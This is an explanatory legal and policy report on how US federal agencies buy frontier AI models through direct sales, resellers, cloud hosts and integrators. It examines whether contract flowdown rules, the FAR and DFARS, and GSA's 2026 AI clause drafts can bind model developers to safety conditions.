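# Binding AI model developers to safety conditions when US agencies buy through cloud resellers and integrators

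## How agencies buy frontier models and which contracts link them to the developer

US federal agencies buy access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems on the market, mostly under the same rules as other commercial software. An agency may sign a contract with the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It may also get the model through a company that resells it, hosts it or builds it into an application, in which case it usually has no contract with the developer. The lack of a contract matters for attaching safety conditions to the purchase, such as requirements to test the model before release, keep a published safety framework or report incidents, because the developer makes many of the decisions that affect a model's safety before anyone sells it.

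Four kinds of firm take part in these purchases. The model developer trains the model. A cloud host, such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, runs it on its own servers for customers. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds it into a system for the agency. A reseller holds a government contract and sells another firm's product through it, often adding little. The firm that signs with the agency is the prime contractor and is responsible to the agency for performance. Some firms fill two roles, as Google does by both training and hosting the Gemini models.

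| Supply route | Who signs with the agency | Who runs the model | Who handles the agency's data | What the developer has signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Developer | Developer | Developer | The government contract |
| Order-taking reseller | Reseller | Developer | Developer; the reseller normally sees only the order | A distribution agreement with the reseller |
| Cloud-hosted model | Cloud host, or a reseller of its services | Cloud host | Cloud host; the developer only if the terms send data on | A licence or similar agreement with the cloud host |
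| Integrator's application | Integrator | Usually a cloud host | Integrator and cloud host | An agreement with the host, the integrator or both |

These are the usual arrangements, and real purchases often mix them.

### Direct sales and resellers under OneGov

Through its OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates software prices for all agencies at once. The programme's stated aim is to deal directly with manufacturers, but many of its early limited-time offers run through resellers, according to its web page, *OneGov IT*. GSA calls this an intentional transition until it has more direct contracts in place.

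The announcement of Anthropic's first OneGov deal could mislead readers about whom agencies contracted with. GSA (2025) announced an agreement "with Anthropic" to offer its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. But according to the purchase guide from Carahsoft, a large government reseller, the offer was available only on Carahsoft's own contract under the GSA Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies place orders. An agency that took the offer therefore had Carahsoft as its prime contractor, whatever Anthropic and GSA had agreed between themselves. The first ChatGPT offer also went through Carahsoft. Under its *OpenAI Federal Government Purchase Guide*, agencies were to buy on a GSA Schedule contract, for a period ending on 30 September 2026.

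GSA describes the replacement deal for ChatGPT as a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, due to start on 1 October 2026, with half off usage-based prices. It is more open than the earlier deal because agencies can order directly, through resellers or through supported cloud marketplaces. Two agencies can therefore pay the same discounted price for the same model but have contracts with different firms. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed with a new agreement on 27 October, at 40% off and with no minimum purchase. GSA lists the Multiple Award Schedule as the vehicle for Gemini, xAI's Grok and Perplexity, but this does not show whether the contractor is the developer or a reseller, since manufacturers and resellers can both hold Schedule contracts. Some OneGov contracts are clearly direct, such as the October 2026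 contract with a Maryland company reported in Konkel's *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026). For any other deal, a contracting officer has to check which contractor is named on the order.

The clearest example of a direct sale is a purchase outside OneGov. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services gave notice that it intended to award Anthropic a contract without competition, to keep its existing Claude deployment running until it could hold a competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's reason: "Claude is Anthropic's proprietary model family". Anthropic would be the prime contractor, so the department could write a safety condition straight into the award and hold Anthropic to it. But the department would be in a weak position to get Anthropic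 to agree to one. Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude.

### Cloud hosts and integrators

Amazon Web Services has a OneGov agreement of its own, with up to $1 billion in credits for civilian agencies until the end of 2028, according to GSA. An agency can use Amazon's cloud to call another firm's model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers. Its contract is then with Amazon or with a reseller of Amazon's services, and the developer's promises sit in a commercial agreement with Amazon that the agency has not signed. (Buying through a cloud marketplace is not always the same thing. A marketplace can be merely the shop, with the developer still running the service.)

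In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight firms to deploy AI on its classified networks. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) lists among them developers such as OpenAI and Google, as well as the hosts Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An agreement with a host does not by itself bind the developer of every model on that host's servers.

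The best-known example of the integrator route is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military targeting and intelligence platform that has run Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon also had a direct agreement with Anthropic, a two-year prototype deal from July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the developer's direct agreement may not fully determine how a model is used when it reaches users through an integrator. A separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern instead, with different rights and remedies. An official may therefore have read the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, including any limits on use (which were bitterly disputed in 2026), and still not know the terms for Claude inside Maven.

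An agency can also switch an application to another developer's model while the application stays in service. FedScoop reports that the Food and Drug Administration's chatbot, Elsa, used Claude until the agency began moving it to Gemini earlier in 2026. A safety condition that named one developer would have lapsed at that point unless it also covered replacements.

Part 51 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rules, lets an agency give its prime contractor written authority to order from GSA sources. GSA confirms that this includes OneGov agreements, with their negotiated prices and terms. An integrator with this authority could buy model access on those terms, but this helps with safety only if they include a safety condition.

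### Privity, flowdown and shared responsibility

Under the rule lawyers call privity of contract, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be held to it, with few exceptions. An agency that buys from an integrator has privity with the integrator, the integrator with the cloud host, and the host with the developer. If the developer drops a promised test, the agency can normally complain only to the integrator, and the integrator can demand only what its own agreements give it. Tillipman observes that statutes, by contrast, bind firms that never signed anything. The law firm Jenner & Block warned in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, its commentary on a June 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause, that some firms supplying the AI might have no contract with any agency and might not know that their product supports federal work.

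The standard remedy is a flowdown clause, a term that the prime contractor must repeat in its agreements with the firms below it. The Energy Department already uses one for AI. Its 2026 clause on "unbiased AI principles", which concerns ideological neutrality in model outputs, flows down to subcontractors at every tier (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). Under a flowdown clause, each firm makes a separate promise to the firm one step up, which can enforce it. The agency still has no privity with the developer, and the terms stop at the first company that refuses to sign.

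Tillipman argues that requirements pass down the supply chain even without a mandatory flowdown. Prime contractors certify that they comply with their contracts, and a false certification can expose them to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages for false claims on its money. This gives them a strong reason to write incident reporting, audit cooperation and limits on training with government data into their subcontracts and API terms. The argument explains why a prime contractor would ask for these terms, but the developer's agreement depends on bargaining power, and an integrator that buys a standard service from a large cloud host has little.

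A shared-responsibility model is a written division of duties between a cloud provider and its customer. In ordinary cloud computing, the provider secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer manages its user accounts, permissions and data. Supplying a frontier model also involves a developer and often an integrator, but the usual division covers only the provider and the customer. It is binding only once the parties make it part of a contract.

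### Safety conditions that only the developer can meet

An agency buying an AI system might want evidence that the developer tested the version it is buying for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before release. It might want the developer to keep to a published safety framework, which describes the capabilities that would lead the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. It might also want warning of model changes and reports of serious incidents.

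Testing before release is the clearest case of a duty that nobody else can take over. Until release, the developer has the only copies of the model, and outsiders can test it only with the developer's permission. A cloud host receives a finished product. An integrator can and should test its own application thoroughly, but by then the developer has already released the model. Nobody else can take over the duties in a safety framework either, because it covers choices about training and release that no customer makes. The information needed for incident reports is more spread out. The integrator will see problems in its own application, the host may see misuse of its servers, and only the developer is likely to learn that several customers have had the same fault.

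Agencies could not easily do the developer's testing themselves, even with full access. Tillipman explains that their buying teams generally lack the technical expertise, test environments and classified threat information, which is why the government tends to centralise such assessments. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it has tested models before and after release under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

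These agreements link the government to developers without involving resellers or integrators. They are voluntary, and the agency that buys a model is not a party to them. According to Tillipman, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessment reports while the government implemented a new executive order. An agency could still ask a bidder for evidence of a CAISI test, but the developer or CAISI would have to supply it.

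### What federal clauses require in December 2026

No published federal contract clause in force in December 2026 requires a developer to test a frontier model for safety or to keep a safety framework. The executive order of June 2026 comes closest. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Tillipman nevertheless expects agencies to use purchasing to compel participation. An agency can make participation a pass/fail condition of an award, or give bidders a better rating for it, without a new statute or regulation. This forecast is plausible because voluntary cloud-security guidance became a condition of sale in the past. Unpublished agreements, such as those for classified networks, may contain safety terms that outsiders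 cannot check.

The clause GSA has put in force is about data. It took effect on 19 October 2026, as planned (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a class deviation, an authorised departure from the purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts, which let agencies use it ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and Government Data goes into the model or comes out of it. Government Data broadly means what the government submits and what the model returns.

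The prime contractor must use best efforts to check its subcontractors, pass the clause down to those that design, develop, deploy or operate AI that processes Government Data, and collect attestations (signed statements of compliance) from them. It must also tell the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours. This reporting duty is limited for safety purposes because it covers only breaches of the clause. Discovering that a model can help write malware, for example, would not trigger it if nobody had broken a term. The definition of a subcontractor also depends on handling Government Data, which may leave out a developer whose model runs entirely on someone else's servers.

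One part of the clause does involve testing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, praises it for combining notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. These tests can help an agency check whether a new version still does its work properly, but they come after the developer's own safety decisions and do not replace them. GSA describes its terms similarly, saying the OpenAI agreement includes them "to help safeguard government data".

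The public debate about AI in the FAR also gives little reason to expect a quick change. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 experts asked the council that writes the FAR to set standards for AI, but the missing rule it describes concerns agencies' own use of AI to evaluate bids.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a federal benefits agency places a one-year, $4 million task order with an integrator to buy an AI assistant for caseworkers. A task order is an order under an existing contract, here the integrator's GSA Schedule contract, which includes GSA's AI clause. The assistant will find passages in policy manuals, summarise case files and draft letters for a caseworker to check.

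The integrator builds the assistant on an existing closed-weight model instead of training its own. The model's developer keeps its weights, the numbers learned in training, private. A cloud host runs the model, and the integrator writes the scaffolding around it, which consists of the instructions, the search through the manuals, the filters and the links to the case system. Case files pass through the integrator's software to the host's servers, and the developer does not receive them.

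Three agreements connect the parties. The agency has its task order with the integrator, the integrator has accepted the host's standard service terms, and the host has a licence from the developer. The host's terms require its customers to follow the developer's usage policy, which sets out what they may do with the model. Most of the $4 million pays for the integrator's staff. The host collects usage fees and passes a share to the developer.

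The agency wants the developer to test each version of the model for dangerous capabilities before release, follow its published safety framework throughout the order, and report serious incidents. The agency can put these terms in the task order, and the integrator might well sign it. But the licence between the host and the developer predates the task order, and neither the agency nor the integrator has seen that licence.

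## Deciding whether the developer counts as a subcontractor

Two legal questions determine whether a safety condition in an agency's contract with an integrator or reseller can also bind the developer. The first is whether the developer is a subcontractor, and the second is whether the agency may require its prime contractor to pass this particular clause to a commercial supplier. Lawyers have argued over the definition of a subcontractor for decades, but the limits on passing clauses down are the harder obstacle for safety conditions because they protect commercial suppliers whether or not those suppliers count as subcontractors.

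### The broad definition in the FAR

In Part 44 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers subcontracting, "subcontractor" means any firm that supplies goods or services to a prime contractor or another subcontractor. The firm's size, its place in the supply chain and the title of its agreement don't matter. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud host seems to fit, since the host supplies the integrator and the integrator supplies the agency.

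The definition of a subcontract is a little narrower, covering contracts to furnish supplies or services "for performance of a prime contract or a subcontract". A developer signs its licence with a cloud host to reach all the host's customers, often long before any particular agency places an order. Read literally, the two definitions could make the developer a subcontractor that has never signed a subcontract, so there would be no document in which to put a flowdown clause. The wording also lets a contracting officer argue that the licence is for performance of government orders, because the host relies on it to perform each new one.

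Few rulings help here, and the most useful one that lawyers cite concerns flu vaccine. National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Determining Who Is a ‘Subcontractor’ Under the FAR* (2026) describes the 2006 case of General Injectables & Vaccines, a company that had promised vaccine to the Defense Logistics Agency and failed to deliver because the manufacturer temporarily lost its licence. The company argued that the failure was not its fault. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defence contracts, held that the manufacturer was the company's subcontractor "by any rational definition of that term", since the company could not perform without it. A reseller of model access depends on the developer in much the same way. But the board was deciding who should bear the loss when a supplier fails, not whether the agency could have imposed a clause on the manufacturer.

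Based on the case, the guide suggests that a prime contractor ask whether it could perform the contract without a given vendor's goods or services. For an assistant built on one developer's model, the answer is usually no, at least until the integrator has tested a replacement. If a vendor supports both the government contract and the company's other business, the guide suggests asking whether the company would need the vendor without the contract. A cloud host would keep its licence for a popular model even if it lost every federal customer, so this test weighs against treating the developer as a subcontractor. The guide recommends treating a vendor that supports both kinds of work as a subcontractor when the government share of its work is identifiable and significant.

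Companies use their own criteria to tell subcontractors from suppliers. *Subcontract Management From A to Z* (Gallacher, 2024), a training course for contractors, lists some of them, including whether the vendor must meet the prime contract's statement of work, whether it deals with the government customer, and whether the purchase is a new award or falls under an existing relationship. Under most of these criteria, a model developer would be only a supplier. But Gallacher warns that the distinction may have no legal force and that any vendor whose product goes into a government contract, however far down the supply chain, is probably a subcontractor. A contractor that wrongly treats a developer as a supplier may fail to pass down a mandatory clause, which would breach the prime contract. However, Gallacher knew of no reported case in which the government had prosecuted a company for using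 its own criteria.

The developer of an open-weight model, which publishes the weights for anyone to download, is hard to count as a subcontractor, even on the broadest reading of the term. The FAR defines a contract as a binding relationship in which the seller must supply something and the buyer must pay for it. A firm that downloads free weights pays nothing, and the developer doesn't have to supply it with anything further.

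### Standing agreements and the word "commodities"

Developers and hosts may be able to avoid having their licences treated as subcontracts under section 1906 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, *List of laws inapplicable to procurements of commercial products and commercial services*. For the purposes of the section's subsection on subcontracts, the term "subcontract" excludes a contractor's agreements for the supply of "commodities" that the contractor intends to use on many contracts, with the government and with others, and that are not identifiable to any one of those contracts. The licence between a host and a developer has most of these features, because it serves thousands of customers at once and no part of it can be matched to a particular government order.

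It is much less clear whether access to a model is a commodity, and there seems to be no published ruling on it. Metered access resembles a commodity in some ways, since the host sells every customer the same thing by the unit at a standard price. But in ordinary usage commodities are goods, while a model that runs on someone else's servers is a service and a licence is a permission to use intellectual property. Gallacher also notes that a House bill for fiscal year 2019 used wider language, which would have excluded standing agreements for "a commodity, a commercial product, or a commercial service". The final law dropped the proposal. The extra words would have been unnecessary if "commodity" already covered services, but a dropped proposal is only weak evidence of what an older law means.

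The matching definition for the Defense Department has since changed in the same direction. National Law Review's *New Year, (Potentially) New Definition for “Subcontract”* (2023) quotes the version from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017, which also said "commodities". The current version, which Congress last amended in December 2025, says "products or services". Congress did not change the civilian wording, so a developer that sells through a host to a civilian agency has a weaker argument than one that sells to the Defense Department the same way.

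The civilian exclusion has other gaps. It covers agreements that "a contractor" enters into, while the defence version also covers a subcontractor's agreements. In an integrator's application, the firm that signed the developer's licence is usually the host, which is a subcontractor at most. The exclusion also applies only within its own subsection of section 1906, and the FAR's rules on passing clauses down do not include it. Regulators opened FAR Case 2018-006 to add it, but had not published a proposal by December 2023. The rewritten Part 44 repeats the first half of the statutory definition, on transfers between affiliated companies, but omits the second half, on commodities.

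In the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the older text of *4.1701 Definitions*, which governs an annual inventory of service contracts, defines a first-tier subcontract to exclude long-term arrangements for materials or supplies that benefit several contracts. The definition in 44.001 has no similar exclusion, which is a reason to read it broadly. Because the two definitions differ, the same licence can count as a subcontract under one part of the FAR and not under another, so a safety clause should include its own definition of a subcontract, as GSA's AI clause does.

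Section 1906 would matter more if Congress passed a procurement law on AI safety. The FAR must list the laws that do not apply to commercial subcontracts, and a new procurement law normally goes on the list unless the FAR Council decides in writing that exempting those subcontracts would not be in the government's best interest. A law stays off the list if it carries civil or criminal penalties, or if it refers to section 1906 and expressly overrides it. A statute requiring contractors to buy only tested models could therefore fail to bind the developers of those models because its drafters had not included that override. However, the section does not allow the government to waive a law for subcontracts under a prime contractor that resells another firm's product "without adding value".

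### Clauses an agency may pass to a commercial supplier

Even if the developer is a subcontractor, the agency cannot freely choose which clauses to apply to it. Under 44.402(b) of the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency must not require a contractor to apply a clause to a firm supplying commercial products or services unless the clause is listed in 52.244-6, a standard contract clause. The November 2025 version lists 21 clauses, some with alternative wordings. They cover matters such as business ethics, whistleblowers, human trafficking, privacy training, security and the use of US-flagged ships, but none is about AI.

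The rule protects "subcontractors, or suppliers", so the same list limits what an agency can require whether the developer is a subcontractor or a supplier. The agency therefore gains nothing by accepting a host's argument that the developer is only a supplier. Whether the model is a commercial service matters more. A model that the developer sells to businesses on ordinary terms will normally qualify. A model that the developer trains specially for an intelligence agency might not, and the agency would then be freer to insist on its own terms.

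Nearly all agencies already use the rewritten FAR Part 44, although it is not yet a permanent regulation. GSA's version took effect on 3 November 2025, according to GovWin's *Small Business Subcontracting Implications Under Revised FAR Part 44* (2025). The FAR Council proposed Part 44 as a formal rule on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, found no date for a final version in the proposal.

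An agency that wants a safety clause to flow down has two main ways to deal with this rule. The government can write a new clause for everyone that applies to commercial subcontracts. It did this in 2026 with FAR 52.222-90, which implements an executive order on diversity programmes and flows down to suppliers at every tier, including commercial ones. Or an agency can authorise a deviation from the FAR, which is how GSA issued its AI clause. A cautious agency would state that the deviation covers 44.402(b), so that a supplier could not later argue that the flowdown was unauthorised. A contracting officer working on a single order cannot take either step alone.

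The officer can ask the prime contractor for a result. Section 44.402(b) limits the clauses that an agency can force on suppliers, but it does not prevent the agency from requiring an integrator to deliver, for example, the developer's test report for the version in use. The integrator must then get the report by agreement or find it among the developer's publications. The developer has still promised nothing, and the integrator bears the risk, so it may charge more or refuse to bid.

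The agency's power to approve subcontracts is no substitute, because that power does not apply to prime contracts for commercial products and services, including GSA Schedule contracts. Even where it applies, contracting officers may not approve a subcontract that would oblige them to deal directly with the subcontractor.

In a direct sale the developer is the prime contractor, so none of these limits on flowdown apply, but there is still some constraint on the terms themselves. The trade association paper *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) cites a statutory preference for commercial terms, under which purchases of commercial products should add only the clauses that the law requires or that match normal commercial practice. It uses this preference to argue against GSA's terms on data ownership. A developer could make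 the same argument about a safety condition, but it would be weaker if the condition only repeated what the developer had already published in its own safety framework.

### The Pentagon's stricter rule

The Defense Department will have less freedom than civilian agencies. Section 1824 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 added section 3459 to title 10, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors* (2025). It contains two separate bans:

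- Subsection (a) covers subcontracts for commercial products and services. The Secretary of Defense may not require a clause in one unless the clause is on a list in the DFARS, the department's supplement to the FAR, or a short set of statutory exceptions applies.
- Subsection (b) covers "other supply agreements". The Secretary may not require any clauses in these at all, outside the same exceptions, even if the clauses are on the list.

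Section 3459 refers to section 3452(c)(2), part of the U.S. Code's *Relationship of other provisions of law to procurement of commercial products*, for the meaning of "other supply agreement". That passage doesn't use the phrase, but it excludes from the term "subcontract" agreements for products or services that a firm intends to use on multiple contracts, with the department or with others, and that are "not identifiable to any particular contract". The natural reading is that these excluded agreements are the "other supply agreements".

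If so, a developer's standing licence with a cloud host is a fairly clear example of a supplier agreement. The distinction between supplier and subcontractor makes little difference at a civilian agency. It matters more at the Pentagon, where the rules allow some clauses for subcontractors but almost none for suppliers. The integrator could weaken the developer's argument that it is only a supplier by arranging a separate deployment and licence for one defence contract, which would make the service identifiable to that contract. Opening a separate customer account with the host would probably not be enough, because the licence between host and developer would not change.

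The two bans also start at different times. Subsection (a) applies only to subcontracts signed after the department first publishes the required lists in the DFARS. Subsection (b) has no such delay, so on its face the ban on adding clauses to standing supply agreements has applied since the act became law on 18 December 2025. BSA describes the whole limitation as taking effect once the lists are published, but that is true only of subsection (a).

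The department had not published the list by 23 July 2026, when BSA filed its comments, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. A month before those comments, Wiley wrote in *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026) that many of the act's deadlines for the department fell in June and that contractors should watch the rulemaking. Under a new default in the rewritten DFARS, which Wiley describes in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, a clause does not apply to commercial products and services if the instructions for using it do not mention them. This default serves a similar purpose to the list, but it is a rule for reading existing clauses, and Wiley does not present it as the list.

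The department could add an AI safety clause to the list without an act of Congress, because it may include clauses that rest on laws, executive orders or its own acquisition policies. That would satisfy subsection (a), but to reach a standing licence under subsection (b), the clause would also need one of the exceptions, which cover certain existing statutes and any future statute that refers to section 3452 and overrides it. The Pentagon can avoid these restrictions by signing with the developer directly, as it has done with several developers.

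Section 3452 does not authorise the department to waive laws or clauses for the first subcontract below a reseller that adds no value. Section 3459 borrows section 3452's definitions but does not repeat this exception. A defence agency buying through a reseller could argue that Congress meant to let agencies bind the developer, while the developer could argue that section 3459 is a separate ban with no exception for resellers. The question will stay open until the department's rules or a court settle it.

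### The senators' letter and the two-regimes argument

Section 3459 binds the Secretary of Defense, not GSA, but it has become part of the argument over GSA's AI clause. On 11 June 2026, Senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd wrote to GSA's administrator, Ed Forst. According to BSA, they complained that GSA was making prime contractors answer for their AI subcontractors' compliance, even where those subcontractors had no contract with any agency, and they cited section 1824. By then GSA had published only its March draft, which Jenner & Block describes as covering any service provider in the chain "whether or not a subcontractor". Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June. Six days is a short time to rewrite a clause, so the letter may have had little to do with the revision.

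BSA took the senators' point further in its comments on the June draft. Defence and intelligence agencies place a substantial share of the orders under GSA's contracts. BSA argues that once the Pentagon publishes its list, defence contracting officers will not be able to require flowdown of GSA's clause unless the list includes that clause, while civilian agencies ordering under the same GSA contract will still have to require it. An integrator that sold the same assistant to a benefits agency and an Army office would need two sets of terms with one developer. BSA calls this unworkable and says agencies might avoid GSA's contracts as a result.

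BSA's argument depends on the undefended assumption that the Secretary of Defense has "required" a flowdown clause when GSA writes it into its own Schedule contract and an Army office then places an order. That is not obvious, because the Army could say that GSA required the clause. A defence contractor would answer that the Army chose the contract knowing what was in it, and that Congress cannot have meant to let the department escape the ban by buying through GSA. Both positions are reasonable, and there seems to be no decision on the point.

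The DFARS exists because defence contracts carry clauses that civilian contracts do not, so different terms for defence and civilian orders are not a new burden in themselves. But it would be unusual for the defence side to have the lighter terms. That could affect safety conditions more than BSA's complaint about paperwork suggests, because a developer offered two sets of terms has a strong incentive to hold out for the lighter one and let civilian agencies decide whether they can do without its model. The Pentagon could remove much of the conflict by adding GSA's clause to its list, although standing licences would remain out of reach under subsection (b).

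BSA's more basic objection, which does not depend on the Pentagon, is that contractors have little power to make developers accept government terms, because firms that build on models do not sign a new agreement with the developer for each government contract. It describes the clause as a demand that contractors "flow up" requirements. BSA has an interest in the outcome, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft as well as many firms that build on other companies' models. Still, its description of how the licences work is plausible, and it explains why the standing-agreement exclusions matter so much. BSA asks GSA to limit the clause to developers and to drop mandatory flowdown. Together, these changes would leave the clause binding developers only when they sell directly, and agencies buying by other routes would get a disclosure of which models they were using.

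### Results for the four supply routes

The table applies both questions to a clause that is not on the FAR or DFARS list, such as a new safety condition. It assumes an ordinary commercial model and no deviation from the FAR. The Pentagon column also shows the effect of section 3459.

| Supply route | Is the developer a subcontractor? | May a civilian agency require the clause? | What changes at the Pentagon? |
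|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | No, it is the prime contractor | Yes, as a term of the contract itself, if the developer agrees | Nothing, as section 3459 covers only agreements below the prime contractor |
| Order-taking reseller | Almost certainly, especially if the reseller places a purchase order for each sale | No | Subsection (a) bars the clause once the list is out, unless the exception for resellers survives |
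| Cloud-hosted model | Probably under FAR 44.001, but its standing licence may not be a subcontract | No | Subsection (b) probably bars the clause already, because the licence serves many contracts |
| Integrator's application | Probably, if the host is itself a subcontractor; the licence raises the same doubt | No | The same as for a cloud-hosted model |

A deviation would change the three civilian answers from "no" to "yes", but it would affect only what the agency may demand of its prime contractor. The developer would still have to accept the term.

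In the running example, the developer of the model behind the caseworkers' assistant is probably a subcontractor under the FAR's broad definition, because the integrator cannot deliver the assistant without that model. The main weakness in this conclusion is that the licence between host and developer predates the task order and serves all of the host's customers, so the host can argue that the licence is not a subcontract for this order. The exclusion for commodities would help the host only modestly, since it is doubtful that a model is a commodity and the host signed the licence as a supplier to the integrator, not as the prime contractor.

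Winning that argument would not be enough for the benefits agency, because its three conditions, on testing, the safety framework and incident reports, are not among the 21 clauses in 52.244-6. Without a deviation, the agency may not require the integrator to impose them on the host or the developer. GSA's AI clause in the integrator's Schedule contract does not authorise the agency to add its own safety terms to the flowdown. Section 3459 is irrelevant because this is a civilian order. The agency can ask the integrator itself to promise the three results, and the integrator can ask the host for matching terms, but the host is free to refuse.

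## Writing the clause: the three versions GSA produced in 2026

GSA wrote three versions of its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in 2026. Each reached firms that have no contract with the government in a different way. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for whoever supplied the AI. The June draft assigned each firm in the supply chain a role, and each role had its own flowdown clause. The final version applies to firms that handle the government's data. None of the three is a safety clause, but anyone drafting a safety condition also has to choose how to reach these firms, and the June approach suits that purpose better than the one GSA adopted.

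### March: the prime contractor answers for everyone

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", but did not define that phrase. It defined a "service provider" as any firm outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". The definition covered these firms, including model developers, whether or not they were subcontractors.

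The main rule was in paragraph (c). A contractor that used a service provider's AI system was "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause", regardless of the contractor's effort or knowledge. If a developer had secretly trained a model on an agency's prompts, a blameless integrator would still have been in breach. Several other paragraphs placed duties on "the Contractor and Service Provider" together. But a service provider was by definition not a party, so the clause could not bind it, and paragraph (c) made the prime contractor responsible for those duties.

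The draft gave the prime contractor no standard term to pass down. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* notes that the clause was not a mandatory flowdown, so each contractor had to negotiate its own protection. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that the contractor was responsible for firms that were not its subcontractors and models it did not control. The parties to an order could agree to revise some paragraphs of the draft, but not paragraph (c), so an agency could not relax the rule for a single order.

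This approach has some merit. Government buyers ordinarily hold the prime contractor responsible for performance and let it choose its suppliers, and an integrator that could lose a contract over a developer's missing safety test would have a reason to prefer developers that publish their results. However, the integrator would need other developers to choose from and a way to tell whether a developer had complied. Developers test their models internally before release, so the integrator would be guaranteeing facts it could not check. It might raise its price, decline the work, or sign anyway and give the agency an assurance it had no basis for.

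### June: a role for each firm

Industry objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA published a second one on 17 June. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments before any "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". The draft's title now referred to safeguarding data within large language models instead of safeguarding AI systems. The clause now applied only if a model would process Government Data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models that were incidental to the purchase.

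The June draft dropped the term's catch-all meaning and defined four roles, which followed the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes them as follows:

- An LLM Developer designs, trains or makes available the foundational model.
- An LLM System Operator hosts and runs the model on cloud infrastructure.
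- An LLM System Integrator selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use, for example through system prompts and guardrails.
- An LLM Service Provider delivers the finished application directly to government users.

Each role had a companion clause for the prime contractor to pass down. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these requirements had to reach every firm in the supply chain, including those with no part in the prime contract.

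Prime contractors would have had to work out which roles each vendor filled, and one firm can fill several. Google, when selling Gemini through a reseller, would be the developer, the operator and probably the service provider. GSA may have expected trouble, because it asked commenters "Do you understand how to implement the flow-down clauses?" and whether the draft defined the roles clearly.

Of the three versions, only the June draft gave the developer duties simply because it had developed the model. Once the clause applied to a purchase, the developer had these duties even if it never saw a prompt. The duties covered data, but a drafter could have put safety duties in the same place.

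### September: following the data

GSA released the final text at the end of September. It covers more products than the June draft in one respect, because it expressly includes document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, but it reaches fewer firms in the supply chain. GSA removed the four role definitions, and flowdown now depends on two tests, which appear in Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

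The first test is a new definition of "subcontractor". It covers any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that sells goods or services "in connection with the contract", either to the prime contractor or to a firm below it, and that "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The second test is whether the subcontractor's work involves designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring a language model that processes Government Data as part of the purchase. If it does, the prime contractor must pass the clause down.

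The first half of the definition is broader than the FAR's wording, which covers contracts "for performance of" a prime contract. A standing licence between a developer and a host might well be "in connection with" a government order that depends on it. The second half narrows the definition. Will, who covers procurement for FedScoop, likewise says that flowdown used to depend on a subcontractor's role and now reaches only subcontractors that handle government data.

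The final text also distinguishes a "fully open model", whose developer publishes its code and datasets as well as its weights, from an "open-weight model", whose developer publishes only the weights. Prime contractors need not pass down the terms on foreign origin and control for fully open models or open-source components, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models, which include most well-known downloadable models.

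### From due diligence to best efforts

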